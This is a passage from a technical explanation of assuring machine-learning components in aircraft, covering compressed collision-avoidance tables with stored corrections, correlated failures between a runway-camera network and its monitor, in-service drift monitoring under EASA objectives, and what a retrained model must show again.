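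HCAS uses 40 small networks, each replacing a table of 53,792 entries, and VCAS uses nine networks, each replacing a table of about 4 million entries. The researchers trained and tested the networks on the complete tables because the task is to compress known answers, with no unseen data to generalise to. They then ran every entry through the networks and stored the errors.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
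| Entries the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A system based only on tables needs at least 4 GiB, but a current flight-management computer has about 512 MB. Both combined systems answered in under a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, and collision avoidance needs only one answer a second. Corrections make up nearly all of the VCAS system, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing them more compactly would reduce the system to about 20 MiB.

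The network's quality affects only the system's size. A poor network needs a longer list of corrections, but the combined answers still match the table at every entry. Christensen and colleagues conclude that the generalisation gap is zero and that the check satisfies many of EASA's objectives, including those on stability and robustness.

That conclusion is sound for performance at the listed points but too broad for robustness. Real speeds and distances usually fall between the points, and the system rounds them to the nearest one, whereas the original tables interpolate. A small sensor error can move an input to an entry with different advice. The check also does not cover inputs outside the tables or mistakes in the tables themselves. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. The researchers estimate that each part of a full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion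 states, so the sizes above do not predict those of a certified product.

Designers cannot build a safety net in this form for the runway camera, because nobody can list every possible image and its correct answer. They can build only a crude version, such as a list of airports where the system switches the camera off. The list protects crews from the solar farm only after somebody has identified that hazard.

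### When one cause defeats both model and monitor

In the opening calculation, the network fails on one approach in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1% of those failures, so one approach in 100,000 has an undetected failure. If fog impairs both the network and the monitor, and the monitor misses half of the failures, the rate rises to 50 in 100,000. Even if fog causes only a tenth of the network's failures, and the monitor misses half of those and 1% of the rest, it misses 5.9% overall, and the system's failure rate is almost six times its limit.

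Separate tests of the network and the monitor can hide this dependence. If p(c) and m(c) are their failure rates in condition c, and E is the average over conditions, then

E[p(c) · m(c)] = E[p(c)] · E[m(c)] + Cov(p, m)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the network and the monitor tend to do badly in the same conditions. Suppose fog affects 1% of approaches. In fog, the network fails on 5% of approaches and the monitor misses half of those errors. In other conditions, the network fails on 0.05% and the monitor misses 0.5% of the errors. Averaged over all approaches, the network fails once in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1%, as the designers wanted. But they fail together on 2.5 approaches in 10,000, which is 25 times the product of the two averages, even though their failures are independent within each condition.

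Measuring the monitor on the network's own failures avoids the problem but takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of failures, developers need to see it catch about 300 in a row. If the network fails once in 1,000 approaches, collecting that many failures takes about 300,000 approaches, as many as testing the whole system directly. Developers can produce failures faster in a simulator or by altering images, but artificial failures may be easier for the monitor to catch than natural ones.

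When applicants duplicate a function, EASA tells them to check that items required to be independent have uncorrelated errors. That check should cover fog, glare and snow separately, because errors that seem uncorrelated on clear days may be correlated when visibility is poor.

A monitor is more useful when it works on a different physical principle from the component it checks. Radar and satellite navigation are largely unaffected by fog that obscures a camera's view, so they are better monitors for a camera-based network than a second network that uses the same image. Even two networks trained by different teams may have the same gaps in their training data. Pilots are also an imperfect check, since glare that hides a sign from the camera may hide it from them too.

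Engineers also look for shared causes of failure by tracing everything on which both channels depend, such as power, processors, clocks and maps. If the first 300 metres of a runway are closed and the map is out of date, the camera and the satellite receiver will agree on a position that leads to the closed section. Using different sensors does not prevent this error, because both channels rely on the same outdated map.

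None of this proves independence, so a cautious assessor can limit the credit for the monitor. If tests suggest that it misses 1% of failures, the assessor might assume that it misses 10%. The network must then fail on fewer than one approach in 10,000, and it takes 30,000 failure-free approaches to support that claim. The extra testing is reasonable because the assessor does not have to trust the more optimistic figure. EASA is similarly cautious. It does not let applicants use an architecture to reduce assurance levels within a learned component, although it allows different levels for separate learned components in one system.

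### Recording and drift in service

The initial assessment assumes that the fleet will meet the conditions in the ODD about as often as expected. Under EASA's objective SA-02, the applicant identifies which data the system must record to check such assumptions and detect falling performance. Under SA-03, the applicant defines the measures, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. For aircraft, EASA suggests handling this like the periodic maintenance checks already used to find hidden failures.

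For the runway camera, an airline could record the network's position estimates and, after landing, compare them with a precise satellite track. It should keep the images that triggered an alarm and a random sample of the others. If it kept only the alarm images, an error that both the network and the monitor missed would never appear in the data.

Drift in the inputs is the easier kind to detect, because the airline can compare brightness, sun direction or detector scores with those in the development data. With tens of thousands of approaches, a statistical test will flag even harmless differences, while a new pattern on one runway may be hidden in the average across all runways. The thresholds therefore need to be based on how much a difference affects performance.

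Drift in performance matters more but takes longer to confirm. The earlier fleet of 20 airliners makes about 2,400 approaches a month. If the network normally fails once in 1,000 approaches, the airline expects two or three failures a month. An alarm set at seven failures in a month would go off by chance in about one month in 86. If the failure rate doubled, the alarm would have a 21% chance of going off in a given month. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, the airline expects about one failure in three years, and even a tenfold increase could go unnoticed for a year.

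EASA therefore asks applicants to record near misses and signs of "safety margin erosion" as well as accidents. For example, a growing disagreement between the camera and the satellite track is useful evidence long before it becomes dangerous. EASA also suggests repeating the initial safety analysis with data from service.

European rules already provide a way to act on the results. Manufacturers must collect and analyse reports, notify the authority of possible unsafe conditions and investigate them. If the condition is unsafe, the authority can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct it within a set time. The methods specific to learned components are less settled. EASA expects good practice to emerge from experience, and its 2026 conference paper recommends that authorities ask applicants about detecting drift and degradation. EASA also warns that protection against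 attacks on a learned component may weaken faster than in other aviation technology, so the threat assessment needs updating too.

### What a retrained model must show again

When the data reveal a fault, developers may retrain the network on new images. Retraining can change every weight, so the result is a new model even if its architecture, size and task are the same. Proofs about the old weights no longer apply, and the developers have to produce new evidence for everything that depends on the weights: performance on the test set, the generalisation bound, stability, robustness, and all the tests of the version that runs on the aircraft.

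Developers who retrain a component can keep the hazard assessment, the safety target and the operational design domain (ODD) if the use has not changed. They can also keep the test procedures and any test images that did not guide the retraining. If a new condition has extended the ODD, they must check again that the data cover the ODD.

As with military systems, an update can lower the overall failure rate and still introduce new faults. Suppose the old network fails on 20 of 10,000 test approaches and the new one on 12. If the old network handled nine of those 12 correctly, crews may meet unfamiliar errors at airports where they have learned to trust the camera. Developers should report the new failures separately and examine each one.

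The monitor needs new tests as well, because its miss rate depends on which errors the network makes. A detector that uses values inside the network needs at least a new threshold. A conventional monitor that compares the camera with satellite navigation can stay the same, but its developers must still measure what share of the new network's failures it catches. Safety nets are easier to update, because engineers can run the new networks through the complete tables and replace the stored corrections without new flights.

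### Finding failures after they have happened

Checks in service find some failures only after passengers have been exposed to them, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA issued an emergency directive within days of the first crash, in October 2018. Investigators had data and the FAA had the power to act, but the directive did not prevent a second crash, which killed 157 people less than five months after the first.

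The objection is weaker against a monitor that acts during the flight. If the monitor detects a false position at 200 metres and the aircraft climbs away, the system has worked despite the network's failure. Each such event also gives the developers a real failure to study.

The case against relying on in-service recording is much stronger for rare failures that give no warning. If a fault causes one undetected false position per million approaches, and the worldwide fleet makes a million approaches a year, there is a 63% chance of at least one false position in the first year. A year-long flight trial of 29,000 approaches has only about a 3% chance of finding the fault first. Recording cannot help if every approach before an accident looked normal.

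An authority can reasonably accept some uncertainty at approval and reduce it through experience in service when failures would be minor, but the evidence for a camera used to land an aircraft in fog must be sufficient by itself at approval. Under EASA's arrangement, the safety case is accepted first, and continuous assessment then checks whether it still holds but does not replace missing parts of it.
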